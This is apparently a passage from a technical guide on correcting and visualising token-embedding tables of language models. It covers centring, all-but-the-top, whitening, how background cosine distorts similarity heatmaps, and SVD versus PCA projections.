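| C | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.10, 0) |
| D | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0.05, 0) |

C and D point in the same direction in the original table and still do after scaled centring, whereas plain centring makes them point in opposite directions. But scaled centring shrinks the distance between them from 2 to 0.05, so it is suitable for comparing angles but not distances.

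Published findings conflict on whether rare tokens have longer vectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones, while *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) cites the opposite pattern for language models trained with a softmax. Plotting vector length against token frequency shows which pattern a particular table follows.

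### All-but-the-top

Centring leaves the directions along which the residuals vary most. All-but-the-top, the correction by Mu and Viswanath, removes these as well. It centres the table, computes the principal components u_1, u_2 and so on, and deletes the first D of them from each residual r = w − μ:

w′ = r − (u_1·r)u_1 − … − (u_D·r)u_D.

As a rule of thumb, D is about one hundredth of the number of dimensions. That gives 3 for 300-dimensional vectors, 8 for the smaller GPT-2 (768 dimensions) and 29 for gpt-oss (2,880 dimensions). Mu and Viswanath developed the rule on word2vec, GloVe and similar vectors, mostly with 300 dimensions, so applying it to a table as wide as gpt-oss's is an extrapolation.

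Their published formula takes the dot product of u_i with the original row w rather than with the residual r. This subtracts an extra (u_1·μ)u_1 + … + (u_D·μ)u_D from every row, so the corrected rows no longer average to zero. Using r, as above, keeps their average at zero.

Mu and Viswanath deleted the strongest directions, whereas data compression usually deletes the weakest, because all words share these directions, which influence their vectors in the same way. They also found that the first two components carried a good deal of information about word frequency. This information gets in the way of studying meaning, but someone studying how a model represents frequency would need to keep it. In a transformer's table, the top components might instead separate languages, or program code from prose, so it is worth listing the tokens at both ends of each component before removing it.

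Nobody can recover the deleted components from the corrected table alone. In the toy table, both components have the same variance, so there is no good reason to remove either. Removing the horizontal one would turn both C and D into (0,0), making them indistinguishable.

Mu and Viswanath's correction raised the rank correlation with human ratings (times 100) on seven collections of word pairs by an average of 1.0 points for word2vec and 2.4 for GloVe. They describe the improvement as consistent, although GloVe fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on one collection, RG65. Small neural networks that classify texts also did better with the corrected vectors as input in 34 of 40 comparisons. But Mu and Viswanath reported the best result from several values of D, which favours the corrected vectors. These results date from 2017 and concern vectors that predate the transformer.

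### Whitening

Whitening keeps every principal component but rescales them all to the same variance. If component u_i has variance v_i, the token's new coordinate along it is

x_i = (u_i·r) / √v_i.

A whitened table has an IsoScore of 1 by construction, so a perfect score is no evidence that the correction was useful.

Whitening gives equal weight to directions in which tokens barely differ and directions in which they differ greatly. Suppose a table has two tight pairs of tokens, one at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the other at (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). The variance is 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically, so whitening multiplies the vertical coordinates by 10 and moves the four tokens to the corners of a square. The distance within each pair grows from 0.2 to 2, which is also the distance between the pairs, so the tokens no longer form two clusters.

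When a variance is close to zero, dividing by its square root mostly magnifies noise. Yokoi and colleagues warn about this instability and add that the vectors of rare words are often far from settled even after long training. Bernas and colleagues support the point about rare words with measurements of how far each token's vector strayed from its average position across training checkpoints. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of token frequency, so rarer tokens tended to move more. The pattern was weak or absent in two EuroBERT models. The distances are not relative to vector length, so some of the difference may reflect longer vectors.

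Adding a small constant to each v_i limits the magnification, but the result is then no longer fully isotropic.

### Weighting tokens by frequency

The corrections described so far weight every row equally. Yokoi and colleagues argue that a word's vector represents every occurrence of the word, so averages should weight it by its share of running text. In English, *the* makes up about 6% of text, while *isotropy* is about one word in 29 million. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, so an unweighted mean mainly describes words that hardly ever appear.

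Weighted centring subtracts μ_p, the sum of all rows multiplied by their shares p. Zipfian whitening, named after Zipf's law of uneven word frequencies, continues from there:

1. Subtract μ_p from every row.
2. Multiply each centred row by √p and compute the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the resulting matrix.
3. Multiply the centred rows from step 1 by VΣ⁻¹.

The factor √p affects only the estimate of the directions and variances. Step 3 transforms rare and frequent tokens in the same way.

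If C makes up 70% of a text and A, B and D make up 10% each, the weighted mean of the toy table is (3.6, 0). After weighted centring, C has length 0.4 and D has length 1.6. Yokoi and colleagues want this effect because a frequent word like *the* reveals little about what a sentence means.

But the corrected rows of the toy table have an unweighted mean of (−0.6, 0). In a real table, weighted centring moves the origin towards the frequent tokens, which can leave thousands of rare tokens on the same side of it. A plot that gives every token equal weight may then still show a cone of rare tokens after the correction.

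Yokoi and colleagues tested the method on STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, using word vectors to represent the sentences. Higher scores mean closer agreement with the ratings.

| Correction | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Centring, unweighted | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Centring, weighted | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| All-but-the-top | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| Whitening, unweighted | 52.2 | 56.0 |
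| Whitening, weighted | 66.9 | 66.5 |

Weighted whitening is clearly the best of these for comparing sentences, where words appear in proportion to their frequency. The result may not hold for comparing single tokens. Yokoi and colleagues also corrected hidden states from BERT and RoBERTa, but the gains were smaller, from 63.8 to 64.9 for BERT and from 60.8 to 65.6 for RoBERTa. These tests don't cover the embedding tables of transformers.

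Applying the method to such a table requires running the model's tokenizer over a suitable collection of text and counting the tokens. Yokoi and colleagues got better scores with word frequencies from the evaluation sentences than with general word frequencies. A token that never occurs in the collection has p = 0, so it doesn't influence the correction, but the correction still changes its row.

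### Word-similarity scores before and after correction

Word-similarity results for transformer embedding tables are from 2021 and cover two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The test used five sets of word pairs with human ratings: MEN, Stanford Rare Words, SimLex-999, and separate similarity and relatedness sets from WordSim353. For each pair, the two words' rows in the table were compared by cosine and by dot product. The score is the correlation between these values and the human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the five sets.

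The test left out every pair containing a word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Each tokenizer splits different words, so scores can't be compared across models. Each cell below gives the cosine score first, then the dot-product score.

| Model | Uncorrected | Centred | Scaled centring | All-but-the-top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base-cased | 62.3 / 60.9 | 60.4 / 60.1 | 62.3 / 62.4 | 65.6 / 66.1 |
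| BERT-large-cased | 61.9 / 59.4 | 58.7 / 58.0 | 61.2 / 61.1 | 65.7 / 65.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 66.8 / 66.0 | 66.9 / 67.0 | 67.0 / 67.0 | 66.9 / 67.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 61.3 / 44.8 | 64.1 / 63.8 | 65.5 / 64.2 | 64.4 / 65.2 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 64.7 / 59.5 | 65.0 / 66.0 | 66.6 / 67.3 | 67.9 / 67.7 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 65.5 / 59.2 | 66.8 / 67.9 | 68.0 / 68.2 | 68.1 / 67.8 |

Centring has little effect on most of the cosine scores, but it raises RoBERTa-large's dot-product score by 19 points. The reason is visible when the dot product of two rows is written in terms of the mean and their residuals r and s:

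(μ + r)·(μ + s) = |μ|² + μ·r + μ·s + r·s.

The first term is the same for every pair, so it can't affect a correlation. Each of the next two depends only on how far one of the tokens lies along the common direction. In the toy table, A's dot product is 12 with C and 6 with D, but both are 0 after centring. RoBERTa-large has the longest mean vector of the six models, so these terms can easily outweigh r·s. Dividing by the row lengths, as cosine similarity does, already reduces the problem.

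Plain centring lowered the scores of both BERT models, probably because their tokens had drifted by different amounts. Scaled centring recovers all or most of the loss. Both models were already fairly isotropic by I(W), but that would explain a lack of improvement rather than a loss. RoBERTa-base, which has a much weaker common component (a mean-norm ratio of 0.16, against about 0.4 for the two BERT models), kept the same score.

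The results also differ across the five sets. With cosines, all-but-the-top raised the WordSim353 relatedness score in all six models, by 1.4 to 9.0 points. On SimLex-999, where raters judged strict similarity rather than association, the change ranged from −3.6 to +1.7 points. Scaled centring lowered the SimLex-999 score in five of the six models. So the corrections mostly help a table reproduce associations such as *coffee* and *cup*, and do little to help it identify words that mean the same thing.

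These benchmarks show that the residuals contain information about meaning that the common component partly hides. They test only whole words that have their own token, which leaves out word fragments, punctuation and bytes. The splitting rule also excludes many rare words, even though rare tokens drift furthest.

Agreement with human raters also doesn't show what the network uses. People ignore word frequency when they judge whether two words are related, so removing frequency information from the table can improve agreement with their ratings even if the model relies on frequency for its predictions. Testing whether a model uses a direction requires changing that direction inside the model and observing the effect on its output.

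These models are from 2018 and 2019, and most of the newer input tables described earlier have much lower background cosines. Based on the centring formula, removing the mean should change very little in a similar test on Qwen3-32B or DeepSeek-V3. Removing the top principal components could still matter, because the background cosine does not measure the shape of the cloud.

### Whether more isotropy improves performance

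A better word-similarity score doesn't mean the model would work better with a more isotropic table. Researchers have mostly studied how isotropy affects model performance by changing the geometry during training or fine-tuning, with mixed results.

Gao and colleagues' cosine penalty and Yu and colleagues' gradient gating both improved translation. For embeddings of whole texts, which are made from hidden states, *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) lists several papers in which greater isotropy was associated with better results in sentence similarity and retrieval.

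Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, found no consistent benefit from methods that increase isotropy. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with and without these methods on the nine language-understanding tasks of the GLUE benchmark, three times per setting. Two of the methods, the cosine penalty and spectrum control, act on the output table. Spectrum control makes the table's singular values decline more slowly. A third method maps the hidden states to an isotropic distribution. They tried it only on BERT because it takes a lot of computation.

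Only two of the roughly 100 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, both in RoBERTa. With a threshold of p < 0.05, chance alone would produce two or three such improvements. Razzhigaev and colleagues later wrote that this work showed no statistically significant improvements, which is slightly too strong but right in substance.

In translation, spectrum control raised the isotropy score of multilingual BART's output table from 0.88 to 1.00, but BLEU fell sharply, from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. Ding and colleagues infer a negative relation between isotropy and performance. But the experiment doesn't show that isotropy itself is bad, because forcing a pretrained table into any new shape during brief fine-tuning may be harmful. The cosine penalty left both the isotropy score and BLEU almost unchanged, so its results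 are little evidence either way.

In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), Rudman and Eickhoff introduce I-STAR, a method that can raise or lower the isotropy of hidden states during fine-tuning. Lowering isotropy improved performance on most of the tasks and models they tried, and raising it tended to make performance worse. The ALBERT model showed no strong relation between isotropy and performance on two tasks. They also found that the cosine penalty moves the mean to zero without making the vectors more isotropic. This follows from their definition of isotropy, which ignores the mean, so their results are not evidence for or against the claim that a common component in an embedding table does harm.

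Spreading vectors too evenly may make them harder to cluster. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* reports that Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found that greater isotropy doesn't necessarily improve text clustering. It also reports that Mickus and colleagues (2024) argue that isotropy trades off against the properties that clustering and classification need. The four tokens that whitening moved to the corners of a square are an extreme case of this trade-off. These findings, too, concern contextual embeddings rather than embedding tables.

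In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied output tables by training 108 small language models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, varying the amount of text, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Their main measure was effective rank, which describes how evenly a table's singular values are distributed. It equals e raised to the entropy −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values.

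Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. As batch size increased, effective rank consistently rose, but the loss first improved and then got worse. Weak weight decay lowered effective rank and made the output vectors more similar to one another, yet the models with 4 and 8 million parameters performed best with it. Average cosine and I(W) also did not predict performance reliably.

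Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the claim that a low effective rank causes small models to get worse late in training. Pythia-14M gets worse at the same time as its effective rank drops. A model with almost the same configuration but differently arranged attention layers showed neither change. Another model, trained on less text in smaller batches, had a much lower effective rank and still didn't get worse. A low effective rank can therefore accompany the decline but isn't enough to cause it.

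Some of the smallest trained models had a very low effective rank and a good loss, but compressing them by storing their weights with fewer bits made the loss much worse.

Like other measures based on uncentred singular values, effective rank changes when the points are displaced, even if their shape stays the same. For the displaced sphere described earlier, with singular values in the ratio 5.3 to 1 to 1, it drops from 3 to about 2.2. Some of the variation among the 108 models could therefore come from displacement, which in exact arithmetic doesn't affect a model's predictions if it occurs in an untied output table.

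The results don't support a general rule that more isotropy makes a language model better. Training settings seem to affect both geometry and performance, which would explain why the two often appear related. This is no reason to avoid correcting a copy of the table for inspection, because the copy never goes back into the model.

### What a corrected table shows

A centred input table shows how tokens differ from each other, but the network receives the original vectors. In the toy table, centring makes A and B opposites, but the first layer would still receive (3,1) and (3,−1), which are only 37 degrees apart.

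Later layers may ignore the common component, μ. In a preliminary experiment, Mu and Viswanath found that small neural networks effectively learned to subtract the mean of their input vectors. If a transformer does the same, the centred table is closer to what its later layers use, but this needs testing for the model in question. Models that normalize their input, such as gpt-oss, divide each row by a number that depends on the full row, including μ. A longer common component therefore shrinks the differences between tokens before they reach the first attention block.

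Centring an output table leaves all probabilities unchanged. The stronger corrections do not guarantee this. Scaled centring changes each token's score by an amount that depends on the length of its row, and all-but-the-top deletes whatever the removed components contributed to the scores. Whitening preserves the predictions only if the hidden state's coordinate along each u_i is multiplied by √v_i to offset the rescaling of the table.

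### Choosing a correction

The background cosine is worth checking first. If it is only a few hundredths, centring will change most cosines very little. If it is large, whether to centre depends on how the embeddings will be used.

| Purpose | Correction | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the network receives | None | High cosines may come from the mean alone |
| Comparing how tokens differ | Centring on the whole table's mean | Frequent and rare tokens may still form separate groups |
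| Comparing angles when rare tokens have longer rows | Scaled centring | Distances are no longer meaningful |
| Ranking words by how related they are | All-but-the-top | The deleted components may contain something of interest |
| Comparing texts by their average token vector | Zipfian whitening | Token frequencies should come from similar text |

With all-but-the-top, repeating the analysis with half and twice the usual number of removed components (D) shows how much the result depends on D. Unweighted whitening is hard to recommend for inspecting a table because it can erase real clusters and magnify noise. The weighted version also did far better on sentence similarity.

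## Drawing and reading a similarity heatmap of token embeddings

A similarity heatmap is a grid with the same tokens along both axes. The colour of each cell represents the cosine similarity of two tokens' embeddings. In a raw embedding table, every cosine includes the component common to all the embeddings, so the whole grid can show high similarity even when the tokens are unrelated.

### How the background cosine changes each cell

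Write two rows as μ + r and μ + s, where r and s are the residuals. Suppose every row has length L and every residual is perpendicular to μ. Each residual then has a squared length of L² − |μ|². The dot product of the two rows is |μ|² + r·s, because μ·r and μ·s are zero. If c is the cosine between the residuals, r·s equals (L² − |μ|²)c. Dividing the dot product by L² gives

raw cosine = |μ|²/L² + (1 − |μ|²/L²)c = b + (1 − b)c.

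Here b is the square of the mean-norm ratio. If all rows have equal length, b is almost exactly the background cosine. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the mean vector has length 2.05 and the rows have an average length of 3.96, so b is about 0.27. The table shows how three centred cosines would appear in a raw heatmap with this background and with two stronger ones.

| Centred cosine | b = 0.27 (GPT-2, 12 layers) | b = 0.45 (SmolLM2-135M) | b = 0.99 |
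|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.988 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.990 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.993 |

In GPT-2, the background b gives two unrelated tokens a cosine of 0.27, which looks like weak similarity to a reader who expects 0. The sign is also unreliable, because GPT-2's raw cosine is negative only when the centred cosine is below −0.37. If b is 0.5 or more, the raw cosine can't be negative.

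At b = 0.99 the differences are so small that all three values round to 0.99 at two decimals. Low-precision arithmetic can also erase these differences. BF16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so the format stores 0.988 and 0.990 as the same number.

Background cosines as high as 0.99 occur in hidden states rather than in the embedding tables described earlier. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) made sentence embeddings from GPT-2's hidden states and found an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. The effect is mild in most input tables from recent models.

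### How unequal lengths can reverse the order

As long as the rows have equal lengths and perpendicular residuals, the background shifts and compresses the cosines but keeps them in order. In general, each token has its own angle to μ. If a_i is the cosine between token i and μ, then for any two tokens

raw cosine = a_i a_j + √(1 − a_i²) √(1 − a_j²) c,

where c is now the cosine between the parts of the two vectors that are perpendicular to μ. The first term is a separate background for each pair. A token that lies close to μ has a high a_i, so its whole row and column tend to look bright.

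Suppose μ has length 2 and all residuals are perpendicular to it. Half the tokens in the vocabulary have residuals of length 1, and the other half have residuals of length 4. P and Q are unrelated tokens with short residuals and a centred cosine of 0. X and Y are related tokens with long residuals and a centred cosine of 0.3. The raw cosine is 4/5 = 0.80 for P and Q, but only (4 + 16 × 0.3)/20 = 0.44 for X and Y.

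| Pair | Raw cosine | Position on a stretched colour scale | (cosine − b)/(1 − b) | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q (unrelated) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| X and Y (related) | 0.44 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.3 |
| P and X (unrelated) | 0.40 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |

In the third column, the colours run from the lowest raw value, 0.40, to the highest, 0.80. The false similarity between P and Q gets the brightest colour, and the real one between X and Y is barely visible. Rescaling the colours cannot fix this, because it leaves the order of the cells unchanged. The fourth column uses the background cosine of this vocabulary, 0.45, and has the same problem. Centring recovers the correct values because it changes the vectors before the cosine is computed.

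In a real table, tokens like P and Q are most likely to be rare, since rare tokens have drifted furthest in the common direction. A bright block of rare tokens in a raw heatmap is therefore weak evidence that they are related. Older word vectors had similar problems. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) describes words that have a high cosine with many others, and reports that words of similar frequency score higher than their meanings justify.

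Large reversals are probably uncommon among ordinary words. In the word-similarity tests described earlier, centring changed the cosine scores of the six models by about 3 points at most. Reversals are more likely when a heatmap mixes common words with rare tokens or fragments.

### Centring on the vocabulary or on the displayed tokens

Subtracting the mean of the displayed tokens instead of the whole vocabulary can make related groups look opposed. Suppose a heatmap shows ten animals and ten plants. After centring on the whole vocabulary, the centred vectors all have the same length, two tokens from the same group have a cosine of 0.5, and an animal and a plant have a cosine of 0.3. Centring on the 20 displayed tokens instead changes 0.5 to 0.13 and 0.3 to −0.22. The animals and plants now look opposed, although every pair had a positive cosine before this step.

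Centring the embeddings on the mean of the displayed tokens can still help a reader who only wants to see how those tokens differ. The values then apply only to that selection, because adding another token shifts the mean and changes every cell.

Centring on the whole vocabulary can create a false cluster if the table contains rows that were barely trained. For example, Finke found very short rows in a gpt-oss table, with lengths of about 2, while the mean vector μ of GPT-OSS-120B's input table has a length of 22. If both measurements describe the same table, subtracting μ leaves each short row within about 5 degrees of −μ. Any two of them then have a centred cosine of at least 0.98 and would look like near-synonyms in a centred heatmap. Checking row lengths first makes such tokens easy to leave out.

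### Normalising by the background cosine

When only the cosines are available, as with a published heatmap, the previous section's formula (cosine − b)/(1 − b) gives an approximate centred cosine for each cell if b comes from the same table.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, applied this normalisation to hidden states. They compared each model's hidden states for questions that mix two languages with its hidden states for the same questions in each language alone. To estimate b for each layer, they averaged the cosine over random pairs of unrelated questions. This background ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 across ten models, so raw cosines from different models were not comparable.

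Normalising makes the unrelated pairs average 0 in every model, but it enlarges small differences much more in some models than in others. A raw difference of 0.01 becomes 0.05 in Aya-Expanse-8B, where the background is 0.79, and 0.48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it is 0.98. Park and colleagues note that this can exaggerate differences in layers with a background close to 1, and they plotted raw differences when comparing layers.

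The normalised values also aren't true cosines. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, but when questions mixing English with Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, were compared with their two single-language versions, the normalised similarities differed by more than 4 on average. With b = 0.98, even a raw cosine of 0.90 becomes −4. A normalised value outside the range from −1 to 1 is a clear sign that the formula's assumptions have failed. Anyone who has the vectors should centre them instead.

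### Rank-based measures

Replacing cosine similarity with a different measure can also reduce the influence of a dominant component. Parupudi compared 19 measures on text embeddings from 19 models, using seven collections of sentence pairs with human ratings or labels. In the nine models where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the human judgements by 0.055 on average, compared with only 0.001 in the other ten.

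A rank-based measure achieved nearly all of this gain, 0.053. It ranks the entries of each vector from smallest to largest, then correlates the two lists of ranks. Measures based on absolute differences, such as Manhattan distance, also beat cosine in the nine models, by 0.028 to 0.051.

Comparing ranks instead of values helps when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. The vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996 because the first entry dominates. In the ranks, 100 is only one step above the next entry, and the correlation is just 0.2. Parupudi found an extreme case in GPT-2's text embeddings, where one of the 768 coordinates held 41% of the variance. Using ranks there raised the rank correlation with human judgements by 0.148, the largest gain of all.

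Parupudi tested whether the dominant directions were responsible by removing the ten largest principal components from the embeddings. In the nine affected models, the average cosine score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative's advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem, although removing them may also remove other information. The result also suggests that all-but-the-top and rank-based measures mostly correct the same fault.

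Rank correlation doesn't help when the common component μ is spread over many coordinates. If μ is (10, 20, 30, 40) and two tokens have the opposite residuals (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), their vectors are (11, 19, 31, 39) and (9, 21, 29, 41). The raw cosine is 0.997 and the rank correlation is exactly 1, because μ alone determines the order of the entries. Subtracting μ from both vectors before computing either measure gives the correct value, −1.

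Someone working with an embedding table should centre it first and use ranks as a second check. Parupudi did not test embedding tables, and the text embeddings came mostly from English models and short texts. The benefit of switching from cosine to ranks had a linear correlation of 0.69 with the average cosine between random pairs, compared with 0.95 for the share of variance in one coordinate. A high average cosine alone is therefore a poor reason to switch to ranks.

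Centring the table is different from computing the ordinary correlation between two rows. Correlation subtracts a single number from each row, the average of that row's entries, which leaves most of μ in place. In the text embeddings, correlation ranked the pairs almost exactly as cosine did.

### Frequent words

Even without a strong background, cosine similarity may treat frequent and rare words differently. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh et al., 2022) tested this on BERT's hidden states, using 5,423 pairs of short texts that share a word. Experts had labeled whether the word has the same meaning in both texts, and a cosine above 0.8 counted as "same meaning". Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, the experts labeled 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above 0.8.

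The cosine fell with word frequency even among pairs labelled as having the same meaning, and it still fell when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of dictionary senses. Frequent words tend to have more meanings, but that doesn't fully explain their lower similarity.

They attribute this to the wider scatter of a frequent word's hidden states. For each of 39,621 words, they measured the smallest sphere containing the vectors of ten occurrences. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. This explanation can't apply to an embedding table, where each token has a single vector. A raw heatmap of a table can still understate the similarity of frequent tokens, because they share less of the common component than rare tokens do. Centring should reduce this effect.

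When Zhou and colleagues predicted human similarity ratings from the cosine between hidden states alone, they explained 44.3% of the variance, and adding word frequency raised this to only 44.6%. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later method that discounts each vector's length according to the word's frequency, and reports that it effectively solves the problem. Cosine divides by the vectors' lengths, so discounting the length of a frequent word's vector raises its score.

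### Whether the model determines the cosines at all

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection by showing that training a model on dot products can leave the cosines undetermined. They study linear recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

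Suppose two items have the vectors (1,1) and (1,−1), with a cosine of 0, and a user has the vector (1,2). The user's dot products with the items are 3 and −1. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 3 changes the items to (3,1) and (3,−1) and the user to (1/3, 2). The dot products are still 3 and −1, so the predictions are the same, but the cosine between the items has risen from 0 to 0.8.

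The penalty on large numbers determines whether training picks one of these solutions. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, every such rescaling is equally good. When the vectors also have as many dimensions as there are items, one valid solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If training penalises the two matrices separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues point out that the cosines from this solution may still not be the best measure of similarity.

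They illustrated this with simulated data for 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three heatmaps of the same trained model, each with a different rescaling, look very different from one another, and a fourth, from a model with separate penalties, looks different from all three.

The same freedom exists in the output table of an untied transformer that ends with layer normalisation. If you double the normalisation's learned scale and bias for one coordinate and halve that coordinate of every output vector, every score stays the same, but the cosines between the output vectors change. Centring can't remove this freedom, because it only moves the origin. Whitening can, because it gives the same result for every such rescaling, but it has the drawbacks described in the previous section. The argument is weaker for input tables. In a model such as gpt-oss, which normalises each vector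 before the first attention block, rescaling one coordinate changes the number by which the model divides all the others.

Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not test any. In the word-similarity results for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, most correlations with human ratings were 0.6 or higher, which suggests that cosines in trained embedding tables are far from arbitrary. The objection applies most strongly to comparing exact cosines between models, because part of the difference may come from how each model scales its coordinates.

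They also suggest comparing items by the model's predictions instead of its internal vectors. For an output table, this would mean checking which tokens receive high scores at the same positions across many texts. This comparison doesn't depend on how the coordinates are scaled, but it requires running the model.

### What centred input tables show

For the six recent models whose background cosines appear earlier, Shravan also centred each input table on its whole vocabulary and listed the five tokens with the highest cosine to each of 20 strings. The strings formed four families of five, such as *run*, *runs*, *running*, *runner* and *ran*.

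Most of the neighbours of *run* were the same word capitalised or with a leading space or punctuation mark. In DeepSeek-V3, all five of the nearest neighbours were of this kind. *Runs*, *running* and *runner* did not appear in the top five.

The score in this study is the share of neighbours that differ from the original string even when spaces, outer punctuation and capitalisation are ignored. It was 0.54 across all four families, so 46% of the neighbours were spelling variants. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 for Gemma-3-1B to 0.65 for DeepSeek-V3. A table of random vectors scored 1.00 because an unrelated token counts as much towards the score as *running* does, so a high score doesn't mean that a table captures meaning well.

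Two of the families distort the overall score because some of their words consist of several tokens, whose vectors Shravan averaged. If *magnetize* and *magnetized* each consist of two tokens and share the first, their averages have a cosine of about 0.5 even if all the token vectors are unrelated and equally long. The two families without this problem scored 0.32, so about two thirds of their neighbours were spelling variants.

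This is good evidence that spelling variants are often the closest tokens in modern input tables, but it doesn't show that *running* is far from *run*. A vocabulary can easily contain *run*, *Run* and *RUN*, each with and without a leading space. The other five variants then fill the whole list of *run*'s neighbors, so *running* could rank sixth or far lower.

Shravan trained a smaller model, with 124 million parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens and examined the ten nearest neighbours of 48 strings. Only about 10% of these neighbours were spelling variants, and 28% were on a hand-made list of words from the same family. The neighbours of *nation* included *world*, *population* and *regime*. The longer neighbour lists, different strings and much shorter training could all contribute to the difference from the six published models.

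Shravan says that centring is essential for this kind of search and that related and unrelated pairs are hard to tell apart without it. This is plausible for SmolLM2-135M, which has a background cosine of 0.45. In the other five tables, the background narrows the gap between related and unrelated pairs by at most about 13%, so searching them without centring would probably have given similar neighbours.

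In a heatmap, whether *run* has a leading space can matter as much as which word is chosen. If some words have a leading space and others don't, part of the pattern may reflect spelling rather than meaning.

### A checklist for a trustworthy heatmap

The centred cosines of unrelated tokens vary around 0. In a round cloud with d dimensions, their standard deviation is about 1/√d, or 0.036 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A heatmap of 20 unrelated tokens contains 190 pairs, and the highest cosine among them will typically be about 0.1. Much plotting software stretches the colours from the lowest to the highest value by default, which can make this noise look like a vivid pattern. Real embedding clouds are less round, so chance similarities can be larger.

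- Name the model and state whether the heatmap shows its input table, its output table or a tied one.
- List the exact tokens, including capitals and leading spaces. Use only words that have a single token, and leave out rows that are far shorter than the rest.
- Give the background cosine b of the raw table, and state whether the values are raw or centred. Centre on the whole vocabulary unless the figure is only about differences within the selection.
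- Compute the cosines in 32-bit precision, especially if b is close to 1.
- Fix the colour scale in advance and use it for every heatmap in the comparison. For centred values, put the neutral colour at 0. Leave the diagonal blank, because every token has a cosine of 1 with itself.
- Include at least ten random tokens, some of them about as frequent as the words of interest. A similarity that is no higher than the cosines among these tokens is not evidence of a relation.
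- Add a pair of spelling variants, such as *run* with and without a leading space, as an example of a high similarity in the same table.
- Choose the order of the tokens before computing the cosines. Software that sorts tokens by similarity can produce blocks from random vectors, so if sorting is necessary, sort a grid of random tokens in the same way for comparison.

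## Drawing and reading a two-dimensional projection of token embeddings

A two-dimensional projection replaces the hundreds or thousands of numbers in each token's vector with two, so every token becomes a point in a scatter plot. Four common methods are singular value decomposition (SVD) without centring, principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE and UMAP. They treat the embedding table's mean vector μ differently, so the same table can look like a narrow wedge in one plot and a round cloud in another.

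### SVD and PCA

SVD finds the direction along which the rows extend farthest from the origin, then the direction perpendicular to it along which they extend farthest, and so on. The plot shows each row's dot products with the first two directions. For a direction c of length 1, the average squared dot product with the rows is

(c·μ)² + (variance of the rows along c).

SVD without centring finds the direction that maximises this sum. PCA subtracts μ first, which removes the term (c·μ)², so it maximises only the variance and the mean cannot affect the plot.

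If μ is long, the first SVD axis lies close to it. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) describes this tendency, and Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, give a condition for it. Rearranged, their condition limits the angle θ between the first axis and μ:

sin²θ ≤ (largest variance − smallest variance) / |μ|².

In a round cloud the two variances are equal, so θ is 0 and the first axis points along μ. In RoBERTa-large, the cosine between the first axis and μ is 0.99, so sin²θ is about 0.02. Since the mean vector has length 2.53, the largest variance must be at least 0.13. That is roughly ten times the average variance over all 1,024 directions, which is consistent with the table's low I(W) after centring.

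It's easy to leave out the centring by accident. Kim and You point out that R's covariance function centres the data automatically, but users have to centre the data themselves before running SVD. They compared plots made with and without centring, using four measurements from each of 150 iris flowers. After they aligned the two plots, most of the points had moved but the overall shapes looked very similar, so a plausible plot doesn't prove that the data were centred.

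A common shortcut is to run SVD without centring, discard the first axis and plot the second against the third. Centring removes only the offset, but this shortcut also removes every difference between tokens along μ. In an embedding table, those differences include how far each token has drifted, which often depends on its frequency.

### A round cloud in 768 dimensions

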